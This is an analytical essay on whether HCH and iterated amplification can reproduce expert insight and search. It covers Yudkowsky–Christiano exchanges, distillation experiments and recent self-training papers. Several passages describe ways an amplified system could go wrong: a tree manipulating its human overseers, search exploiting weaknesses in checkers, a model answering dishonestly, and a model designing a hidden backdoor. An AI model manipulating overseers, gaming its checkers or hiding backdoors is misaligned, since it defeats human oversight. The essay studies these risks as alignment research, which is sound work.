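With memoization, a run of T steps takes at most (T + 1)² answers. Suppose a SAT solver settles a problem in a million Turing-machine steps because it prunes well. A tree with stored answers can reproduce the run, including the pruning, with about 10^12 nodes. Strong HCH can do it with a million, because its relay needs only one node per step. In both cases, short contexts increase the work by at most a polynomial factor, so the total is exponential only if the solver itself takes exponentially long.

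Memoization depends on a store that basic HCH does not have. Each question there goes to a new copy of Hugh who doesn't know what other copies have answered. In their second remark on Theorem 1, Yang and colleagues note that memoization could reduce the repeated work but is not part of the basic recursive model. Ought's idea of saving the response to each view would supply such a store, and distillation might partly serve as one. But the store needs room for every distinct answer. If the run takes 2^n steps, there can be about 2^(2n) distinct answers, so memoization removes only one of the two exponentials.

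Storing answers doesn't make the tree shallower either, because the state at step 1,000,000 depends on the state at step 999,999, and so on down. If each level took a person fifteen minutes, the million-step solver would need more than 28 years, no matter how many people worked at once. Branching over candidates, by contrast, needs very many nodes but few levels. Under the theorems, a tree can run any program, but dividing a program written as one long sequence of steps doesn't make it faster.

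### Whether results about optimal models matter

One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that such theorems are bad news for the proposals. In practice, he wrote, we can't build machines that solve problems outside P. Optimal models trained by HCH or debate would solve such problems, so we can't build optimal models. But existing arguments for the safety of these proposals are about optimal models, and therefore wouldn't establish that anything we actually built was safe.

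The commenter noted that his argument assumes P does not contain PSPACE. Hubinger's later result for weak HCH does not need that assumption, because P and EXP provably differ. For the same reason, no training method could produce a model that correctly answers every question in EXP in polynomial time.

Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter, thought the objection took the classes too literally. He argued that P stands in for what a person can do, and that the first premise then becomes the much less plausible claim that we can't build machines that solve problems people can't solve. His example of the small SAT problem and the trillion numbers comes from this exchange. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, while people have fixed limits.

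Shah granted that real models won't be optimal and that the theorems won't apply to them directly, but he still considered the exercise a worthwhile check. He compared it to proving that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges under idealised conditions. An engineer will break those conditions, but Shah would trust an algorithm much more if it started from such a proof and was then adapted based on experiments. But he found these proofs less persuasive than the original one for debate, because they simulate Turing machines and he didn't expect any of the proposals to work that way in practice.

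Hubinger largely agreed with both. He described his proofs as something like analogies that indicate how powerful the proposals are in theory. He accepted that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily apply to real ones, but thought this meant only that researchers also needed guarantees for models that aren't optimal.

The theorems rule out one possible limit on capability. If weak HCH were confined to P even with perfect nodes, no improvement in training could make it useful for problems beyond P. Shah's comparison is fair to that extent. But the simulations depend unusually heavily on near-perfect nodes. If each node in a relay is right 99.9 percent of the time and nobody corrects its errors, a run of a thousand steps has only a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error. For an even chance of finishing a million steps without an error, a node could make only about one error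 in 1.4 million steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors may build up as recursion gets deeper. They reply that one long chain of reasoning has the same problem, and that discarding a subtask's working at least keeps the mistakes in it out of other contexts. But a wrong answer is still passed to the parent, which in these constructions receives only the answers.

Another commenter raised a difficulty that better nodes would not remove. Placing a problem in a complexity class means claiming that a suitable program exists, not that anyone has it. His example was a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It runs in constant time, but only someone who already has the proof can write it. He also described the reverse case, in which engineers lack a good method for estimating a wind turbine's efficiency and an AI devises one. The calculation never needed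 exponential computing power; people just hadn't written the program yet.

"Access" has the same gap. It requires only that a strategy exist for the person, and for a search problem that strategy can always be to try every possibility. The theorems therefore hold even if nobody knows how to prune the search. A tree that simulates a good solver avoids the same unnecessary search, but only because programmers have already turned their knowledge of what to skip into rules that a node can follow one small step at a time.

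## The view that short subquestions cannot reproduce the insight that guides a search

Programmers can turn what they know about SAT into rules because they can say which branches a solver should skip and why. People who are good at other kinds of search often can't explain their choices this way. A mathematician may sense which approach will work long before being able to justify it. Several critics of HCH doubt that a tree of short questions and answers, however large, could produce that kind of judgement.

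### Zhu's argument from Ramanujan

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu considers the hope that HCH is "ascription universal". Roughly, this means HCH can come to know anything an observer could reasonably say some other computation knows, in which case it "epistemically dominates" that computation. This matters for supervision because a supervisor that knows less than the AI it oversees may not understand why the AI acts as it does.

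Zhu imagines an AI that proves theorems in the way Ramanujan did. His argument has four premises:

1. If HCH is universal, it can come to know whatever this AI knows.
2. To do that, HCH must reproduce the intuitions that led the AI to its results.
3. HCH can reason only through explicit verbal breakdowns.
4. Explicit verbal breakdowns cannot reproduce those intuitions.

If all four premises are true, HCH is not universal. Zhu is more cautious about the fourth, saying only that he has no intuition for why verbal breakdowns should be able to reproduce the insight. He therefore doubts that HCH is universal but does not claim to have disproved it. He also warns that he may have misunderstood what universality requires, which would undermine the second premise. He would see no problem if HCH only had to confirm the AI's results. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have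 since proved nearly all of them by ordinary explicit reasoning.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, and Zhu's evidence for that premise is weak. He knows of no mathematician since Ramanujan who reasoned in the same style. This suggests that books and teaching did not pass the style on, but the style may have depended on a rare talent, and nobody has tried to reproduce it with a large tree of people. Zhu also extends the doubt to the style of every mathematician since Ramanujan, so his case does not depend on Ramanujan alone.

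A commenter replied that people exaggerate how mysterious Ramanujan's insights were, and used the street puzzle as an example. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives 8x² + 1 = (2n + 1)². With p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x, this becomes p² − 2q² = 1.

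That is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. The continued fraction for √2 produces 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and so on, where the fraction after p/q is (p + 2q)/(p + q). Every second fraction solves the equation. The eighth is 577/408, which gives a street of 288 houses and house number 204. The earlier solutions have 1, 8 and 49 houses and the next has 1,681, so this is the only street with between 50 and 500 houses.

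The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation here within a minute, and continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work. He also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every one. On this view, Ramanujan thought much as other great mathematicians do, so anyone who could imitate today's Fields Medal winners should be able to imitate him too.

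The derivation shows that at least one of his insights can be explained in short steps. But whoever wrote those steps knew where they led. A node that has reached x² = n(n + 1)/2 could try dozens of other manipulations, and multiplying by 8 looks promising only to someone who already knows Pell's equation. The search is short because of patterns the solver learned over many years.

HCH can make some use of such patterns, because the context limit restricts what a node reads and writes, not what it already knows. If Hugh were a Fields medallist, every copy of him would recognise Pell's equation. The reply works well for patterns that Hugh has already learned, but less well for a field that nobody has mastered yet, because each copy starts with the same memories and stops after one question. Even if the tree spent a million hours on the new field, no node would have more than fifteen minutes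 of practice in it.

### Yudkowsky's one-day agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a challenge about agents with none of Hugh's expertise. It appears in his 2018 critique of Christiano's approach, which MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published with Christiano's replies inserted. Christiano had asked him to name something that such a system could not do. Yudkowsky proposed agents who are smart but know only arithmetic. Each runs for one day in total, long enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimization.

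Ordinary training improves a neural network by following the slope of its error. Hessian-free optimization also uses information about how the slope changes, so it can take longer steps where the slope is steady. The table of those changes, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so the method calculates the table's effect on one direction at a time without writing it out.

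Yudkowsky admitted that his example, Hessian-free optimization, was slightly obsolete, since nobody used it any more. He chose it because it has no simple metaphor. Someone who has never studied calculus can get a feel for second derivatives from the acceleration of a car, but Yudkowsky saw no comparable picture that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for such a person to use it in an engineering design. Even if such a picture existed, he thought a person who did not understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. The example thus rules out the easy answer that one agent could sum up a hard idea in a sentence and the next agent could build on it.

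He chose a one-day limit because, as he understood the plan, people had to work in short episodes. Nobody could collect enough training examples, he thought, if each one took a month. He agreed that "a civilization of Pauls" with long lives could do nice things. But he understood that the first agents would be less capable than an average person, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

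The challenge forbids the agents from operating a Turing machine that runs a more intelligent program. This leaves Christiano with a dilemma, because either the agents must come to understand the idea, and Yudkowsky cannot see how they would in a day, or they must blindly carry out an algorithm that understands it for them. The theorems about HCH and complexity classes don't help, because in their proofs each node carries out one step of a machine that it need not understand. Yudkowsky accepts that a tree could do this, but objects that the result would not be safe.

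He explains why with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules. Searle used it to argue that the system does not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, and draws a different lesson. If the room is ordering dinner, the person inside has no way to ask for the food he likes. Likewise, good people who operate a machine they do not understand cannot make it pursue good ends, even if they are free to depart from the rules.

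### Christiano's replies

Christiano thought that a system becomes unsafe because something inside it optimizes for the wrong goal. He did not claim that safe parts always make a safe system. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimize for a wrong goal, combine them in a way that doesn't introduce such optimization, and repeat. As long as no step introduced a harmful goal, nobody in the tree would have to understand the whole.

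This allows a middle position between the two sides of the dilemma. A mathematician often relies on a lemma that a colleague proved, knowing what it says and why it is needed without having followed the proof. A node could understand its own question in the same way. But Christiano granted that even well-meaning agents can together carry out harmful optimization, and that this would put the project back where it started. Searching without insight is therefore dangerous as well as compute-intensive. A tree that lacks the insight to guide its search can still try everything and keep whatever its checkers approve. If the checkers have a weakness, a large enough search will find candidates that exploit it. Yudkowsky expected that if a tree evolved answers to win its members' approval, it would end up manipulating them.

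He also doubted that more thinking would always help. He described a neural network that plays Go a little better when it runs for longer, up to some limit. If a second network were trained to reach the same state in fewer steps and then run for longer, it could never play beyond that limit, because there is no outside feedback on whether a move was good. He argued that amplification has the same limit, so it works only if the people in it could become very smart by thinking for long enough.

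Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, "even humans who only have a short period of time", to converge eventually on answers that are good enough. He gave no argument for this in the exchange, and the claim about short periods is the one Yudkowsky disputed. Someone who thinks for ten years remembers most of what they learned, but if 3,650 people think for a day each in turn, each can pass on only what the next has time to read.

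Christiano also proposed testing the objection by experiment. He would not attempt Hessian-free optimization, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought amplification could do things that looked even harder to him. He described the dispute as being about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would make different predictions. AI systems have since developed new algorithms, if the 3-SAT results of October 2026 hold up. But those systems had already learned a great deal of mathematics, so their success provides little evidence about agents who begin with arithmetic.

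### Finding a good way to divide the problem

Even agents with plenty of knowledge must decide which subquestions to ask. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this is the hard part. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* he argues that good interfaces are scarce and that this scarcity is a key bottleneck in creating markets. An interface is whatever one part of a system needs to know about another to work with it. The essay begins with a story from the designer Don Norman about his old refrigerator. Its two dials seemed to set the temperatures of the freezer and the main compartment separately, but one cooling unit served both, so turning either dial affected the whole machine. Two people with one dial each would have kept undoing each other's work.

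In 2022 Wentworth applied the idea to HCH, which he called "The Infinite Bureaucracy". His central, empirical claim is that people find it hard to discover good ways of dividing a problem that nobody has divided before. Assembly lines and competitive markets show that some problems divide very well. But solving AI alignment by division requires dividing every subproblem that comes up, and a single one that people can't divide without missing something crucial could ruin the plan. Wentworth also pointed out that companies still struggle to find good divisions, even though anyone who could do so reliably would make a lot of money.

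Wentworth gives the example of a contract worked out between a business owner, who knows what it should achieve but not much law, and a lawyer who doesn't know the business. However long they talk, he expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better one. He reports seeing the same thing at technology companies, where a designer who could program did far better than a designer and an engineer working together. These are impressions from experience, not measurements, and he presented the whole argument as a deliberately one-sided rant.

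An engineer who agreed with him described why one person may need to hold the relevant knowledge. On his team, the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes to notice that the customer needed something slightly different. A node asked "How can we make this laser more stable?" would never suggest a new algorithm if it had not heard of the old one. The engineer thought that ten people could design something better than any of them could alone, but only by explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped heavily. Replacing them with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would make the project collapse.

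In the chain of ten choices, a good division was the right halfway point, and if Wentworth is right, most of the difficulty is in finding it. A node that can list the possible halfway points can at least test each one. The contract and the laser are harder because nobody has a list of ways to divide the work, and a bad division may still produce answers that look reasonable. Wentworth was much more optimistic about dividing mathematics than about dividing anything that involves the real world, so his argument is weaker against trees that search for proofs than against trees that design a transit system.

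### The case that real tasks can be divided

Christiano and colleagues defended the opposite view in 2018, arguing that coordinating copies of a model is like coordinating a team of people but easier in three respects. The copies don't have to work efficiently, because if ten of them do even 10 percent better than one, the model can learn from the improvement. They can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be easy to do in parallel. And each copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives, so there are no office politics or conflicting interests. Human organisations face all of these difficulties and still often outperform individuals.

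The point about efficiency is the strongest. A 10 percent gain that recurred in every round of training would multiply ability more than a hundredfold in 50 rounds. Assessing a transit system seems to fit this pattern, since each extra consideration makes the verdict slightly better. A search without useful hints does not fit it, because a reasoner who checks one random candidate in the chain of ten choices has only about one chance in 10^13 of finding the solution. Using ten copies would improve the odds tenfold, but the model would still almost never see a correct answer to learn from.

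The comparison with organisations is weaker, because people in organisations work together for years and can interrupt each other at any time. Their success shows that teams can beat individuals, which Wentworth and the engineer both accept, but not that teams could do so with fifteen minutes per member and no shared background.

The benefit of removing politics depends on why organisations fail. Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical of HCH, objected to Wentworth that economists attribute most of the waste in organisations to members' differing interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who broadly shared the same goals and still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks the main difficulty is information. For example, people learn from prices what a resource is worth elsewhere, and they would need to know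 this even if they all wanted the same thing.

Rohin Shah gave a further reason for optimism. When every node is a copy of the same model, that model has to be taught an elaborate working procedure only once, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if HCH depended on such procedures, its supporters should make them central to their proposals and test them on people first.

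### Three claims about insight

These arguments are easy to confuse because they all say that a tree would lack the insight of a good mathematician or engineer. They give different reasons for it:

- **The insight is inexpressible.** Nobody can put it into words that another person could follow.
- **The insight is too long.** Words can convey it, but not within one short context.
- **The insight is too costly.** A tree of short contexts could reproduce it, but only with exponentially many nodes.

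Zhu comes closest to saying that insight is inexpressible, but he says only that he sees no reason to think otherwise. When the insight belongs to an AI, nodes could reproduce its answers, because a neural network is a list of numbers and a procedure for combining them, and nodes could pass those numbers around and do the arithmetic. They would not learn why the AI preferred one line of attack to another, just as the person in the Chinese room does not learn Chinese. So the claim is plausible only about reasons that people can understand. Such reasons exist in the derivation of the street puzzle, for example.

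Yudkowsky argues that the insight is too long. Calculus can be put into words, since textbooks do it, but his agents have no time to learn it. Christiano's side can reply that they may not need to, because a node can ask about a term it doesn't know. Suppose each definition in a textbook relies on three others, and those on three more, through ten levels down to arithmetic. Explaining everything from scratch takes 3^10 = 59,049 questions at the lowest level, but far fewer if nodes reuse stored answers, since the whole book may contain only a few hundred definitions. Looking up definitions is therefore feasible, but perhaps no agent would notice that several ideas from different chapters fit together.

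Wentworth thinks that people often can't tell whose answer is best without a lot of context, and that good ways to divide a problem are rare and hard to find. He doesn't say that the work of finding them grows exponentially, and neither does Zhu or Yudkowsky. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* comes closest, thinking that HCH might need a "super-polynomial" budget to work out how a learned prover reasons, which could mean exponential or something considerably smaller. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, but they don't estimate the difference.

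An insight that is too long for one context can also take too much computation to find by dividing the search. Suppose a field contains a thousand ideas, and a discovery consists of seeing that certain ones belong together. If it takes two ideas, there are 499,500 pairs, and a tree can give each pair to a separate node. If it takes five, there are about 8 trillion combinations, nearly as many as the leaves in the chain of ten choices. But if two of the five already look promising together, the tree can find that pair first and then add the other three ideas one at a time, which takes only about half a million checks. Christiano's optimism requires that important discoveries usually produce promising partial results that a node with a short context could recognise. The sceptics expect that the most valuable discoveries often show no promise until one person has all the ideas in mind together.

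## The view that training can absorb the search

One reply to these doubts is that iterated amplification never runs the exponential tree. A person asks a few subquestions, and a trained model answers each one in a single pass, without delegating further. If the model's answers are as good as those a whole subtree would have produced, the subtree is unnecessary. The model's weights could then hold the insight that makes a search short, so no node would have to explain it or fit it into a message.

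### How the 2018 algorithm avoids the tree

In Christiano and colleagues' notation, H is the human expert and X is the model being trained. Given a question Q, H writes a subquestion, X answers it, and H uses that answer to write the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers Q. A second model, H', takes over most of H's work by learning to predict which subquestion H will write next and what H will conclude from the answers.

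Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with help from X, and the system records every decision H makes.
2. H' trains on those records.
3. The predictor H', in place of H, answers many more sampled questions with help from X.
4. X trains on the questions and answers from the third process.

X starts with questions that H can settle alone and works up to harder ones. The system breaks up each question only once, however deep it is, and X answers the subquestions directly, so a training example takes between 3 and 10 calls to each model. After training, X works alone, and Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as something to discard. They add that X might solve the task in a completely different way from H, and "may learn heuristics that treat the problem holistically".

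X can do this because it reads all of the material once and then answers many questions about it, whereas H and H' have short contexts and never see the whole. In a SAT problem, for example, H might see one clause at a time while X reads them all.

Christiano and colleagues compare their method to dynamic programming, which solves a problem by working out its smaller subproblems first and keeping the answers in a table. In their version a neural network replaces the table, which makes distillation an approximate form of memoization. A table needs room for every answer and can return only the answers stored in it. Because the network has far less room, it has to learn regularities, and it will also produce answers to new questions. Some of those answers will be wrong, with no indication of which ones.

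### Five puzzles

The experiments used five puzzles. In each, X receives a context, such as a graph, and answers questions about it. A short program acts as H. It can ask X anything, and it can also ask "primitive" questions, such as whether two points share an edge, which always get a correct answer. The table gives the number of possible questions about one context of the largest size and the number of times the researchers had to consult H during training.

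| Puzzle | What X must work out | Different questions per context | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of a shuffle of 64 items | 3,968 | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one of 64 variables, most of them defined from two earlier ones | 64 | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label attached to the group of linked points that contains a given point | 192 | 20,000 |
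| Shortest path | The distance between two of 64 points, or the first step from one to the other | 8,192 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern | 665 | 10,000 |

The comparison was direct training, which needed tens of millions of correct answers. The system trained by amplification received correct answers only to the primitive questions, but it learned all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown. It used about twice as much computation per question because it had to generate its own training answers.

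The small number of queries to H is the most impressive figure, but it depends on H's job being simple. Each of these programs follows the same few rules every time, and H' only had to learn those rules.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement of this work, states that solving the puzzles by combining all the small steps by hand would take exponential effort. Training avoided that effort, but a lookup table would have too, since none of the puzzles allows more than about 8,000 different questions per context. All five puzzles also have fast direct solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know. The experiments therefore show that X can find a shortcut when one exists, but not what happens when none does.

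The shortest path example comes closest to a search. To find the first step from x to y, H asks X for its best guess. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever of the two X estimates is closer to y. (The printed steps compare distances to the wrong point, apparently by mistake.) H compares only two candidates per question, never all the neighbours, and training on many such comparisons makes X better at choosing the first step.

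### Wildcard search worked through

Wildcard search is the clearest example of what training saves. The context is a function that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. A question is a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, in which a star stands for either digit, and the answer is the sum of the function over all matching strings. H asks about the two patterns formed by replacing the first star with 0 and with 1, then adds the answers. When no stars remain, H can look up the value.

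Suppose that only four of the strings matching 0\*\*1\*\* have a nonzero value: 000100, 001101 and 011110 have the value 1, and 010111 has the value −1. H asks about 00\*1\*\*, which covers the first two strings listed and sums to 2, and about 01\*1\*\*, which covers the other two and sums to 0, so the answer is 2. Working this out in full would take a tree with 15 splits and 16 leaves, one for each way of filling the four stars.

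During training, X first learns patterns with one star, because H can answer those from two lookups. H can then answer patterns with two stars by asking X about two patterns with one star, and so on. After four such steps, X can answer 0\*\*1\*\* by itself, without anyone having built the tree with 16 leaves.

Each of the six positions holds a 0, a 1 or a star, so there are 3^6 = 729 patterns, including 64 with no star. A table with one entry per pattern holds the answer to every question about one function. Filling it takes 665 additions, one for each pattern with at least one star, whereas running a separate tree for every pattern would take 3,367.

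That is only a fivefold saving, and all of it comes from sharing answers between questions. Within a single tree, no pattern occurs twice, because H always fills the first star, so storing answers saves nothing for a single question about one function. With more digits, filling the whole table would take more work than searching a single tree. For 30 digits, the table would have 3^30 entries, or about 2 × 10^14, while the largest single tree would have only about a billion leaves.

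So X cannot have succeeded by storing answers. Training also kept presenting new functions, and there are 2^64 functions with no zeros, too many to memorise. X had to learn a method that works for any function. One easy method is to go down the context's list of strings with nonzero values and add up the values whose strings match the pattern, which takes at most 64 checks, however many stars there are.

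### From adding to searching

The question "does this partial assignment have a solution?" produces the same tree, with "or" in place of addition. Suppose a SAT problem has the clauses "x or y", "not x, or z", and "not x, or not z". An assignment lists x, y and z in that order, with 1 for true, 0 for false and a star for an open variable. H can answer 01\* by checking 010 and 011 against the clauses. Both work, so the answer is yes. The same method gives no for 00\*, 10\* and 11\*. Once X has learned these answers, H can answer yes for 0\*\* and no for 1\*\*, and in the next round H can answer yes for \*\*\*.

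Each round extends the labels by one variable. A formula with a hundred variables needs a hundred rounds, and H never combines more than two answers. If X could learn each round's answers from a reasonable number of examples, the exponential cost would disappear. For the chain of ten choices with 20 candidates each, a million examples per level would take about 200 million calls to X, compared with 10^13 leaves.

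The view depends on that condition. In wildcard search, X read a list of all the nonzero values, which is like reading a list of the solutions. In a SAT problem, X reads the clauses, and there may be no short method for determining from them whether a solution exists.

Suppose a formula has 30 variables and one solution. If the variables have a fixed order, there are 2^29, or about 537 million, partial assignments that leave only the last variable open, and the correct answer is yes for only one of them. A training set of tens of millions of random examples will probably not include it. If X therefore learns to answer no every time, H asks two questions in the next round, gets no for both, and records another no. This repeats up to the original question, where no is wrong, even though X has imitated nearly every training answer correctly.

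Choosing training questions carefully can help. For example, a designer could write formulas around a solution chosen in advance, so that X trains on many partial assignments whose answer is yes. Christiano and colleagues warn that the mix of questions has to cover all the subquestions H will ask, and that the designer would be responsible for ensuring this. But examples help only if there is a pattern to learn. X has a fixed size and spends a fixed amount of computation on each question. If a network of moderate size could answer correctly for every formula, it would amount to a fast method for SAT once trained, and most complexity theorists do not expect such a method to exist.

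Errors are a smaller problem than they first appear. Christiano and colleagues found that X was always a little less accurate than the assisted H' it was imitating, and that the assisted H' was slightly less accurate at each depth than X had been one level down. Suppose X wrongly turns a no into a yes once in a thousand answers. If these mistakes are independent, about 64 percent of the noes will have become yeses ten levels up, where an answer depends on 1,023 earlier ones. H can prevent this by asking X for the solution and checking it. Then the only errors that matter are missed solutions along a single path. If X recognises a solvable branch 99.9 percent of the time, a solution survives a hundred levels with probability 0.90. A network can also average out random mistakes, but systematic errors, like those of the model that always answers no, are much harder to remove.

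The case for this view is therefore strong for families of problems with learnable regularities. The industrial formulas that SAT solvers handle easily may be such a family. Training is also more worthwhile when there are many similar problems to solve, because the compute it uses is spread over all of them. It is least worthwhile for a single problem unlike any other, where X has to learn from unfamiliar subquestions.

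### Why games are easier

The best evidence that a network can absorb a huge search comes from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes expert iteration, in which a slow "expert" searches ahead from a position and a fast "apprentice" network learns to predict the move the expert chooses. The expert then uses the apprentice to decide which moves to explore, so it searches better, and the apprentice learns from the improved search.

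AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, works the same way. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds a strong move for one position but yields nothing that carries over to others, while a network can generalise. AlphaZero's network learned to predict the moves its search preferred and the results of games it played against itself, and the program became better than any human player. Go has far more positions than any table could hold, so the network must have learned regularities that make it unnecessary to search most of the tree.

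X corresponds to the apprentice, and H with its copies of X corresponds to the expert. Christiano and colleagues accept the comparison and say the main difference is that expert iteration optimizes an external objective. If AlphaZero's network overrates a kind of position, the program loses games from it, and those losses correct the estimate. Amplification has no external objective to correct such errors. OpenAI describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal and amplification as building one from scratch.

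Yudkowsky thinks this difference is decisive. In the critique that MIRI published, he notes that Christiano asked people to think of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo stays aimed at winning because its search ends in a precise measure of winning. The Go network in his example, which trains on its own later evaluations, has no such measure, so its training has no check on whether it is improving.

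The five puzzles show that an outside score is not always necessary. In wildcard search, the values of the function and the rule of addition together determine every correct answer. If X is wrong about a pattern with three stars but right about those with two, H will correct the error by adding X's two-star answers. Correct answers therefore spread from patterns with no stars, which H can evaluate directly, to patterns with more. Yudkowsky's network has no such base cases, so the comparison is unfair to amplification wherever H's rule for combining answers is exact.

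His objection is stronger when the rule is a judgement. Suppose H asks X whether a lemma looks promising, and X has an unjustified dislike of that kind of lemma. H asks about its parts, X dislikes those too, and so H concludes that the lemma is a poor choice. The next X learns the same dislike. In search problems this can be partly corrected, because a finished proof can be checked, and every proof that passes is evidence about the lemmas in it. But if X talks H out of trying a lemma, that lemma never appears in a proof that could count against the dislike. Questions such as which transit system is better have no final check.

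### Recursive self-training since 2025

Later work has trained language models in related ways, nearly always with an outside check. *LADDER* (2025) has a model write easier versions of a problem it can't solve, then still easier versions of those, and train on them from easiest to hardest. A verifier checks the answers. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 73 percent on the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals, where GPT-4o scored 42 percent and people typically score 15 to 30. The paper also reports that training can stall or collapse when tasks are beyond a model's current ability.

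That fits the idea that labels move up one level at a time, with X able to learn a level only after it has mastered the one below. But the easier versions are practice problems, not parts of the original, and the model doesn't combine their answers. *LADDER* therefore supports the idea that a model can progress from easy problems to hard ones. It does not test whether answers to subquestions can serve as the training signal.

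Another open question is whether self-training expands what a model can find or only helps it find the same things faster. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested this on a small search problem. A 4-billion-parameter model was given two examples of a text transformation, such as a reformatted date, and had to find a short program that would also handle further examples. An exact interpreter checked every program. In each round the model trained on its own correct programs, a procedure that *VERIFY-RL* (2026) traces to an earlier method called STaR.

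Self-training raised the share of tasks for which at least one of eight attempts was correct. On the easier set, the share rose by 6.4 percentage points in the first round and 2.3 in the second, and on the harder set by 3.2 and then 3.9. But when each model had 64 attempts, the original solved more tasks than the trained one in all four training runs. Training had raised the probability of solutions that were already likely and lowered that of some unlikely ones. Strozzi calls this "amplification" as opposed to "compounding", though Christiano uses "amplification" in a different sense.

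The result partly supports the view that training can absorb search. The trained model achieves in eight attempts what used to take more, so it did absorb some of the search, but it did not learn to solve problems beyond the reach of the original model's search. The evidence is limited because it comes from one author, one small model and a few rounds of training. Strozzi also cites contrary findings from ProRL, a method that trains models for thousands of steps. Models trained this way have solved problems that the original model failed to solve in any number of attempts. The model in Strozzi's experiment also never asked subquestions. In Christiano's scheme, the assisted H is supposed to be better than X, so X could learn from more than its own best guesses.

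*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) comes closer to that scheme. Its method, SERA, trains one model to split tasks into subtasks, solve them and evaluate the results using criteria the model writes. A reward for good splitting helped most on tasks whose parts depend on each other, and the learned criteria improved a tree search by selecting which attempts to continue. When the researchers trained the criteria with a reward that needed no verified outcomes, performance got worse. They conclude that their method still depends on such outcomes, and they leave tasks without an exact check to future work. This result is the best recent evidence for Yudkowsky's objection, although it covers only one replacement for an outside score, and others might do better.

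Researchers can also train a model to divide problems well while still running the tree. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that store a long text outside their context and call themselves on pieces of it. The paper reports training a model with 8 billion parameters on filtered recordings of a much larger model working this way. The training took only 48 processor-hours, and the small model improved substantially. It learned H's skill of choosing subquestions, but the search itself still takes place in calls that someone can read. Running the search this way gives up the saving that made distillation attractive, but avoids distillation's most serious difficulty.

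### Whether the overseer can understand the result

X might have found its shortcut without anyone knowing what the shortcut is. This hardly matters for the five puzzles, but it matters a great deal for a model that supervises or assists people, because X could have information about its proposals that H lacks. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore adds a step to the basic method, in which H, assisted by the current model, inspects the model whenever its training target changes. The inspection is useful only if H, with that assistance, can understand the results.

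Such an overseer has to know everything the model knows. This property is called ascription universality, and Zhu doubted that HCH has it. Christiano defines it by comparing the overseer's beliefs with the model's. We can learn the overseer's beliefs by asking it. A model may not answer honestly, or may not use language at all, so Christiano counts as its beliefs anything that an observer could reasonably ascribe to it. For example, if a chess program plays as though a certain position is lost for White, an observer may say it believes the position is lost.

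The overseer "epistemically dominates" the model if someone who knows what both believe would always go by the overseer. Let E be that person's expectation, E1 the overseer's and E2 the model's. Then for any bounded quantity Y, and any suitably simple fact Φ about E1 and E2:

E[Y | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[Y] | Φ(E1, E2)]

Suppose the overseer thinks a bridge design is safe with probability 0.9, while the model's behaviour suggests a probability of 0.4. If the overseer dominates the model, a person who learns both numbers should still say 0.9, because the overseer's estimate already takes into account the information behind the model's. An overseer is universal if it dominates every computation, given resources that depend on the size of the computation. Christiano gives the example of a model that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If there is good reason to think the backdoor will work,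 a universal overseer will know about it.

The definition depends on whose expectation E is, and Christiano presented it as preliminary. He also had to assume that if HCH with a budget of N could simulate a computation, HCH with a budget of kN, for some modest constant k, would dominate it. With k = 10, understanding a model that takes a million steps to simulate would require ten million steps.

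The commenter on Zhu's post who suggested a super-polynomial budget saw no reason to expect so small a factor. To understand a learned theorem prover, HCH might have to disentangle opaque algorithms and then develop new theory to explain why they work. In the commenter's example, the prover relies on an approximate solution to the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, so HCH would first need a good theory of how to assign them. If the budget grew as N^(log₂ N), which is faster than any fixed power of N, a million steps would require a budget of about 10^120.

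Training would then have removed the search for a solution, but the overseer would face an exponential search for an explanation. No one has proved that explanations require that much work, but no one has given a strong argument for kN either. Christiano himself wrote that an intelligible argument for a strategy may be much longer than the strategy, and that he did not expect every good strategy to have one.

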